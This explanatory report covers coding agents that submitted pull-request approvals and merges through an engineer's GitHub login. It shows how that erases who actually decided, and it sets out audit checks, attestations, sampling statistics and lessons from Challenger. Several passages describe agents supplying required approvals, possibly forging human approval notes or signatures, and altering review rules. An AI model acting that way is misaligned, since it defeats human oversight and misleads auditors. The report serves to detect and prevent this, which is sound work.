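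Manji could tell that agents had submitted the approvals because Claude Code had saved transcripts of his sessions. He searched them for commands that approve or merge a pull request, then matched each command to an event in GitHub's records. He counted a match only if the event was within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours of a script that waits for tests. When he checked 30 matches by hand, 29 were right. From 28 September, when the team began working under the rule, his account approved 86 pull requests other than the bot's, and agents had submitted all 86 approvals. Agents or their scripts also made all but seven of the 317 merges from his account.

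None of this shows that the 71 changes were made without human judgment. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and asked a session to enter them. He had left others to sessions that he had instructed to look for faults. He kept no record of which were which, and the transcripts show who issued a command but not who decided that it should be issued. Nobody can now reconstruct how many of the 71 changes a person decided to make.

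The other 192 merges aren't proven human decisions either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. A person decides in that arrangement, but may miss a fault that the agents didn't mention. Manji also asked both engineers how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they know whether an agent prepared a pull request from someone else's account. They answered 2 and 3.

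GitHub can also lose part of a decision even when it is clear who made it. A Bashi AI engineer approved two pull requests on condition of a fix, but GitHub's gate counted the approvals as unconditional and both merged without it. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them. Manji advises putting a condition in a request for changes, because a gate counts an approval in full even if its text includes a condition.

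The 27% comes from two weeks in one repository with a team of three, so it would be a mistake to apply it to other companies. Manji was also studying himself. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered his survey, and had Claude's help with the analysis and writing. The main finding reflects badly on his own controls, so self-flattery is unlikely to explain it, but he may have missed or left out other problems. No auditor has tested his evidence. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, which puts them among the changes he expects an auditor to sample from. He expects the auditor to read them as his own approvals unless the company explains otherwise, and he plans to disclose them. Any company whose agents use people's logins can end up with the same kind of record.

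### A check that anyone can repeat

Manji recalculated whether each merge had met the rule, using GitHub's records of reviews and test runs, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. For each merged pull request, the check has five steps:

1. Identify the author, the time of the merge and the exact revision that merged, meaning the last commit in the pull request.
2. Look for an approval of that revision from an account other than the author's, submitted before the merge. It counts only if it is the reviewer's latest verdict and nobody has cancelled it.
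3. Collect every run of the required test on that revision that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the check.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have passed, and it must have finished before the merge.
5. Pass the merge only if it has both the approval and the test result.

The timing matters because a test that passes ten minutes after a merge can't have justified it. The revision matters because agents keep editing. Suppose Dev Shah approves the invented invoice fix at 2:00, the agent edits it again at 2:05, the new version passes the test at 2:10, and the fix merges at 2:15. The approval and the passing test cover different versions of the code, so the merge fails at the second step.

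For 786 pull requests, the check makes roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it every night. It confirmed all 263 merges into the main branch in October, but many earlier merges lacked the evidence. Only 103 of the 391 merges before 28 September would have passed. Over the next five days, 41 of 59 passed, and the other 18 failed because enforcement lapsed at times. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so someone who checked only that page in mid-October would not have learned of the lapses.

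The check compares accounts, so all 71 approvals submitted by agents pass it. It can show that an approval and a test result came before the merge and covered the right code, but not that a person chose to approve, that anyone read the change, or that the required test was any good when it ran. It is most useful for finding merges with missing evidence. A company that reports a 100% pass rate as proof of human review is claiming more than the check can support.

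### Who merged and who decided

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found the same limit in public projects. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests that involved coding agents, nearly all from the middle of 2025, and noted which account started and merged each one. Accounts that they classified as automated made only 54 merges. In 33 of those cases a person had completed a review first, so the automated account had only carried out the merge. The remaining 21 had no recorded review. A developer may have set GitHub to merge each one as soon as its tests passed, or an agent may have decided alone. The logs record which account carried out each merge, but not who decided on it.

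Chung and Hassan treat those 21 merges, 0.07% of the total, as an upper limit on merges that agents decided for themselves. That limit holds only for agents with recognisable accounts, because Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's "Bot" label and by words such as "copilot" or "devin" in the account name. They would have counted an agent that merged through an ordinary developer's login as a human. People may well have made nearly all the decisions in 2025, but these records can't show it.

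Openly labeling a review as AI-generated doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a public project, crewAI, where 220 of 283 pull requests by agents have a comment from a maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents made the review. On 162 of them, it is the only comment from an account other than the author's. Anyone who reads the comment can tell that AI agents made the review, but a program that counts accounts would record the maintainer as having given outside feedback on those 162 pull requests.

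Records can also omit work that people did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that a reviewer's involvement was sometimes visible only in later commits, and that a third of rejected pull requests had neither a comment nor a failed test to explain the rejection. Chung and Hassan note that their data can't distinguish a thorough review from a 30-second "looks good to me". The presence or absence of a recorded approval is thus only weak evidence of whether anyone examined the change.

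*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools and GitHub's controls with the terms of seven providers. Several providers make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output, but the documentation did not describe a record showing that the customer had checked it at any of nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result. For example, Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that evaluates and approves low-risk pull requests. The approval looks the same whether a person or the feature evaluated the pull request.

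Farrag and Saber read only what vendors publish, and their preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Other readers overturned five of its eight original claims that something was missing from the documentation, so the surviving ones deserve some caution. This claim, however, agrees with what Manji found in practice.

### Remedies, most of them untested

Manji proposes several remedies. Bashi AI had used only one of them routinely during the study.

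| Remedy | What it would add | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own account | Shows which actions agents took | Untested, planned |
| Let only people's approvals satisfy the rule | Stops an agent from supplying the required approval | Untested, planned |
| Record decisions in a channel that agents can't write to | Shows that a person decided | Untested |
| Log every change to the rules, with who or what made it and why | Shows which rules were in force at each merge | Untested |
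| Make merge tools read the required test on the exact revision | Stops a tool from mistaking another result for a pass | In use |
| Run the five-step check on a schedule | Finds merges without the evidence | Run once |

If an agent has its own account, records can show that it acted on a developer's behalf instead of attributing its actions to the developer. GitHub already supports this for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the log marks an agent's actions, records who initiated them and links to the session. Only owners of enterprise accounts can see these entries, which cover the last 180 days, so a company facing an annual audit would need to copy them elsewhere. The page describes filtering for Copilot, but a Claude Code session that uses a developer's login would probably appear as the developer.

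Companies have no settled way to pass this information between their systems. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for access credentials that would show who is acting for whom and what kind of actor it is. The proposal's premise is that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them. It is one person's draft and is due to expire in November 2026 unless renewed.

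An agent with its own account could still approve a colleague's work, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. Manji's answer is a code-owners file, which lists the accounts responsible for each part of the code. If the file lists only people, and the gate requires an owner's approval, agents can comment and even click "approve" without satisfying the rule. People must also keep their credentials away from agents, which could otherwise go back to using a listed account. Replacing the 71 agent-submitted approvals at Bashi AI would have required about seven more human approvals per working day, plus any reading the company expected reviewers to do.

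An organization should say what it expects a person to do before approving a change. One engineer says an approval at Bashi AI means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that the person read every line. That may be a sensible standard for many changes, but an auditor or customer who hears "a second person approves everything" will assume a stricter one.

A written note of who decided is little help if an agent could have written it. In the invoice example, Marsh's agent could have written "Marsh approved this by phone" if it can edit the ticket. The company could instead send a prompt to Marsh's phone and require his fingerprint, provided no agent can operate the phone. The prompt should show the revision, the untested provider failure and the conditions, so that he approves this specific release. The company would then know that Marsh himself gave the approval,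 even if he gave it without thinking.

Changes to the review rule need similar protection. Any agent using Manji's account could approve code changes, merge them and alter the rule. A company should let only named people change the rule, using credentials that agents never hold, and should keep the log of those changes where agents can't access it. Agents helped write the change log that supplies part of Manji's history of enforcement, so he used it only for dates and causes and checked every merge against GitHub's own records.

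Under SLSA, an organisation that claims a control, such as required review, must be able to show that the control has applied continuously since a particular revision. If anyone adds code while the control is off, the claim starts again from a later revision. Under a rule like this, switching off review for ten seconds to add code has a lasting, visible effect, because the company can no longer say that every revision since the original date was reviewed.

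### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was made. A common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps in a software supply chain. Each statement identifies its subject by a digest, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. The statement also gives its type and its claims, such as which tool built the file. The tool that produces the statement signs it with a secret key, and the signature no longer verifies if someone later alters a claim. Before a release, a gate can confirm that the signature is valid and the digest matches, then compare the claims with the company's policy.

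Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose using this format to link agents' sessions to the commits they produce. Both work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases. Their system would store a log of every session, including prompts, tool calls and replies. When someone commits the code, the system would sign a statement that gives the digest of each relevant log and names the models, the tools, an accountable owner and any human reviewers. A later check would block any commit whose statement is missing or invalid. With such a system, Manji could have traced a commit to its sessions before Claude Code deleted the older transcripts, and without searching thousands of them. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report anyone using them.

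They also say that a signature proves only that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has edited it since. The claims inside may still be false or incomplete. In their sample statement, a software tool is the creator, one user, Ada, is both the owner and the reviewer, and no second person appears. A valid signature would prove that the tool had named Ada as the reviewer, but not that she had read anything. Farrag and Saber make the same distinction for in-toto, SLSA and the signing service Sigstore, which can establish that a step ran under a named identity but not that a person reviewed the change.

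A person can sign a decision directly, which is better evidence than a tool's report of it. Some companies required this before coding agents were common. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), 14 interviewees worked in teams or organisations that require signatures on code reviews and audits. A signature gives no protection unless someone verifies it, and interviewees also said their organisations often require signatures on code contributions but don't always verify them.

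If Marsh's signing key is on the laptop where his agent runs, the agent may be able to sign as Marsh, and the false approval will look more convincing than an ordinary click. His key should stay on the phone or another device that no agent can operate. His signature should cover the revision and his conditions, because otherwise someone could attach it to a release he never agreed to.

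## Checking accepted changes afterwards

In the invented invoice example, the signed approval shows that Paul Marsh agreed to release the fix. To find out whether that was a good decision, the company has to meet the commitments in the acceptance record by watching for the events that should trigger a rollback, doing the missing review, and deciding what happens when the acceptance expires.

Monitoring works only if people notice when it stops. Ana Ruiz agreed to compare the company's list of invoices with the mail provider's at 9 each morning. If she forgets on Sunday, nobody will notice a missing invoice, and it will seem as if there were no problems that day. The ticket should alert Marsh if she hasn't entered a result by 10.

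### Deferred review and expiry

Deferred review, which happens after a change has taken effect, is more useful for faults that do damage slowly or only under certain conditions, such as when a mail provider fails. It can't replace earlier review of a change like a deletion, where the harm is immediate and permanent. Its value falls with each day of delay, because the fault has longer to do harm and other engineers start building on the code. The review should therefore be due within days, and the reviewer needs the power to reverse the change.

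Adams and colleagues report that about 26% of changes at Meta recently passed the RADAR checks that allow deferred review. They don't report how many of those reviews took place or what the reviewers found. A team that defers reviews should record how many never happen and what reviewers find in the rest.

When an acceptance expires, the risk owner can close it, renew it or reverse the change. Closing makes sense when the review is complete or the accepted version is no longer running. Renewal is a new decision, so whoever requests it should explain what people have learned since the last decision and why the review still hasn't happened. If nobody decides, the software should fall back to the safer state, which for the invented fix means returning to 1% of customers.

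### Two endings for the invoice fix

Suppose Ruiz finds on Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings that every customer received each bill exactly once. She adds the results to the ticket. But the provider ran normally all weekend, so these results don't show what would happen in the case nobody had tested.

Dev Shah begins his review on Monday with the line "Not checked: Mail provider failure". The test system is working again, so he disconnects the provider during a test billing run. The service skips the unsent invoices because it marked them as sent before contacting the provider. Shah refuses to approve the commit. Ruiz has the agent change the fix so that the service checks whether the provider already has an invoice before skipping it. Shah approves the new version after reading it and repeating the test.

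Ruiz closes the acceptance that afternoon. She notes that the fix ran for three days without losing any bills but contained a serious fault. If she wrote only "no problems", the next risk owner might take the weekend as evidence that such fixes are safe.

Suppose instead that Sunday's comparison shows 31 customers received the same invoice twice. The record doesn't list duplicates as a reason to roll back, because everyone assumed that a fix for duplicates would stop them. Ruiz phones Marsh, the risk owner named in the record. Marsh checks the reason for not waiting, which was to avoid a weekend of duplicates. The fix isn't reliably preventing them, and it could still lose bills, so he tells her to turn it off. The old code will produce more duplicates until Monday, but the company knows roughly what those cost.

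Shah uses the record to identify exactly which version was running. He finds that the fix checks a copy of the database that lags by a few seconds, so a quick retry runs before the "sent" mark appears there. The agent's test had used a single simulated database with no lag. Ruiz records the acceptance as reversed and adds duplicates to the rollback triggers for future fixes. Because the record also includes the model version, she can search for other changes by the same model that relied on the lagging copy.

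She should also add a warning about the lag to the agent's standing instructions. Clinton says Anthropic routinely does this, updating the files that guide its coding agents when an agent discovers a new type of bug.

### Sampling changes too numerous to review

A company that automatically approves 500 fixes a month can't follow each one closely. At 40 minutes each, reading them all would take 333 hours, while reading a sample of 60 would take 40 hours. Software should choose the sample at random after approval, so that neither the agents nor the team can predict which changes someone will read.

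People at Anthropic read a sample of its automatic approvals, with a larger share taken from the riskier ones. They can use the approval log to check whether the AI reviewer approved a change for a sound reason. Clinton warns that the arrangement degrades if nobody samples an agent's decisions. He doesn't give the sampling rate, the results or the length of the shadow-mode trial for new AI reviewers, so outsiders can't judge how much assurance these checks provide.

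If a team reads a random sample and finds no harmful defects, the true rate could still be above zero. When an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. This rule comes from medical statistics. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications.

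If a share *p* of changes is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen changes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty clean changes therefore support a claim that fewer than 5% are harmful, and 300 support a claim of fewer than 1%. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower.

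The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every harmful defect. If they catch only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). The last column below uses *d* = 40%, the share Ruiz assumed when she worked out the value of Shah's review.

| Clean changes in a random sample | Limit if reviewers catch every defect | Limit if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% |
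| 300 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.42% |

The bottom row roughly matches the 1 in 600 diffs that caused incidents in Meta's 2023 test. Few companies could read 1,800 changes carefully to confirm such a low rate, so they also need to count incidents and reverts. Even a huge sample won't expose defects that the reviewers always miss, which is a reason not to rely on an AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the author.

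If one of 300 changes turns out to be harmful, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, assuming reviewers catch everything. That change still counts even if someone has since fixed it. The team can combine samples from several months only while the agents, the checks and the type of work stay much the same.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's estimates become more pessimistic when people combine them. If a company adds the limits for ten separate policies, for instance, the total will overstate the risk it can reasonably expect. The limit is also a poor substitute for *p* in the formula for whether review is worth its cost, because that formula needs a best estimate.

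### Correcting a risk-weighted sample

Reviewers find more defects per hour when they sample risky changes more heavily, but the raw defect rate in that sample is a misleading estimate of the rate across all changes. Suppose a company automatically approves 1,000 changes, of which 100 are higher-risk. Reviewers read 50 of the higher-risk changes and find five harmful defects. They read ten of the other 900 and find none.

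The raw rate is 5 in 60, or 8.3%. To correct it, the company must weight each defect by the number of changes that each sampled change represents. Reviewers read half of the higher-risk group, so each defect found there counts as two, which gives an estimate of ten harmful changes in 1,000, or 1%.

Each change in the lower-risk sample represents 90 changes, so a single defect there would have raised the estimate from 1% to 10%. Ten clean changes are too few to rule out a rate that high, since by the exact formula they are compatible with a harmful rate of up to 26%. Reweighting corrects the estimate, but it can't make up for changes that nobody read. A company that wants to know its overall rate should take a simple random sample as well as a risk-weighted one.

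### Signs that a policy is drifting

Sampling is slow to show that people have become careless, because a careless month may pass without harm. The company can look at how people use the policy instead.

| Measure | What an increase may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances per month | People are using acceptance to avoid the review queue | The team is making more changes of every kind |
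| Overdue deferred reviews | Nobody expects the reviews to happen | One reviewer is on leave |
| Acceptances renewed more than once | A temporary exception has become permanent | The review depends on a supplier |
| Approvals within seconds of opening the record | The risk owner isn't reading it | She discussed the change beforehand |

The company should compare each measure with the total number of changes and track it over time. It should also read some of the cases, because the numbers alone don't show whether the explanation is harmless or worrying. Anthropic has a dashboard of what Clinton calls its "vitals", though he doesn't list them. He does report that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. At any company, a sudden fall in that share would be worth investigating, since it could mean better code or a less attentive reviewer.

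None of these measures should become a target. If managers judge a team by its overdue reviews, the team can improve its numbers fastest by marking reviews as complete without doing them. Pressure to clear a list of old problems was also part of the history of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced how both organisations came to accept damage to the O-rings.

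Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. Engineers later calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA used this narrow margin to justify further flights. Then, on a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. That ring had never sealed, and the gas had also damaged its backup.

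In July, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify delaying a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row. Engineers believed that a low-pressure leak test had failed to reveal the bad ring, so NASA relied on a test at higher pressure. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty protecting the rings. Damage to nozzle joints rose from 56% of flights at the previous pressure to 88% at the new one.

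In December, NASA asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell recommended closing the O-ring problem while his team was still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure, but that staff had mistakenly entered it in the tracking system. Challenger flew five days after that entry, with no record of a constraint or a waiver. Enforcing the constraint might not have fixed the fatal fault, because the constraint concerned the nozzle joints and the joint that failed was between two sections of the booster. NASA had seen similar damage there but had imposed no constraint.

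The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Their 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even a random sample of 24 safe flights would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12%, and these included few launches in cold weather. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Managers missed this pattern the night before the launch because they compared only the flights with damage. A team investigating a bad change should also look at similar changes that went well.

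In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) says she thinks the Commission misunderstood the waivers. She explains that a launch constraint called for an extra review and did not automatically stop a flight. A waiver was a signed document recording that the review had taken place. She argues that NASA's managers and engineers followed the rules and made an honest mistake together. They treated unexpected damage as a danger sign, analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle returned safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

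NASA's layers of review didn't stop the process. Engineers might argue for a day at the lowest level, but by the top level their analysis had been cut to two pages and ten minutes. The signals were also confusing, Vaughan writes in *System Effects*. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. She finds the same pattern in NASA's acceptance of the falling foam that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, 17 years after Challenger.

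Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but questions her claim that nobody did anything wrong. People can follow rules while using them as cover, so compliance doesn't prove good faith. He also notes that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the official records suggest.

Some evidence supports his doubt. In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe", another word in the memo, was a routine NASA category for the effects of a failure, but this doesn't easily explain Boisjoly's fear. Still, her view that both managers and engineers had come to regard the damage as acceptable fits the long record of joint decisions better than the view that managers simply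 overruled engineers.

A company that relies on written acceptance should be more worried by her account than by the Commission's, because in hers signatures and extra reviews didn't prevent the drift. Mulloy had both imposed the constraints and waived them, so the company should not let one person renew the same acceptance indefinitely. After the first renewal, the decision should go to someone more senior outside the team. Each renewal request should also contain evidence about the unchecked risk itself, such as a test of what happens when the mail provider fails, and not just the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

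### When to suspend automatic approval

The company should write the conditions for suspension into the policy and let software enforce them, so that nobody has to argue for a stop while work is waiting. Automatic approval should stop in any of these cases:

- A harmful change gets through. Meta can pause RADAR for the particular use that caused an incident. If the company can't tell where the fault came from, it should suspend the whole policy.
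- The sample puts the rate of harmful changes above the level that the risk owner accepted.
- The agent or the AI reviewer moves to a new model. Earlier results may no longer apply, so the new version should go through a trial period first.
- The company loses sight of what is happening, because logging has failed, the gate has lapsed or too many deferred reviews are overdue.

Checking a change only after an incident would often be too late. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that it can be hard to identify the cause when several changes go live close together. The same problems weaken RADAR's 60-day history test, which depends on people recording incidents and tracing them to the right source.

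Someone who isn't under pressure to deliver the delayed work should decide when to restart approvals. Vaughan reports that even after Challenger, the safety offices at NASA's centres got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Before the restart, engineers should find the cause, look for the same fault in live changes and check that the fix works. Approvals can then resume with a lower daily limit.

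Suspension also sends more changes to human reviewers, possibly more than they can read, so the company should slow its agents down at the same time.
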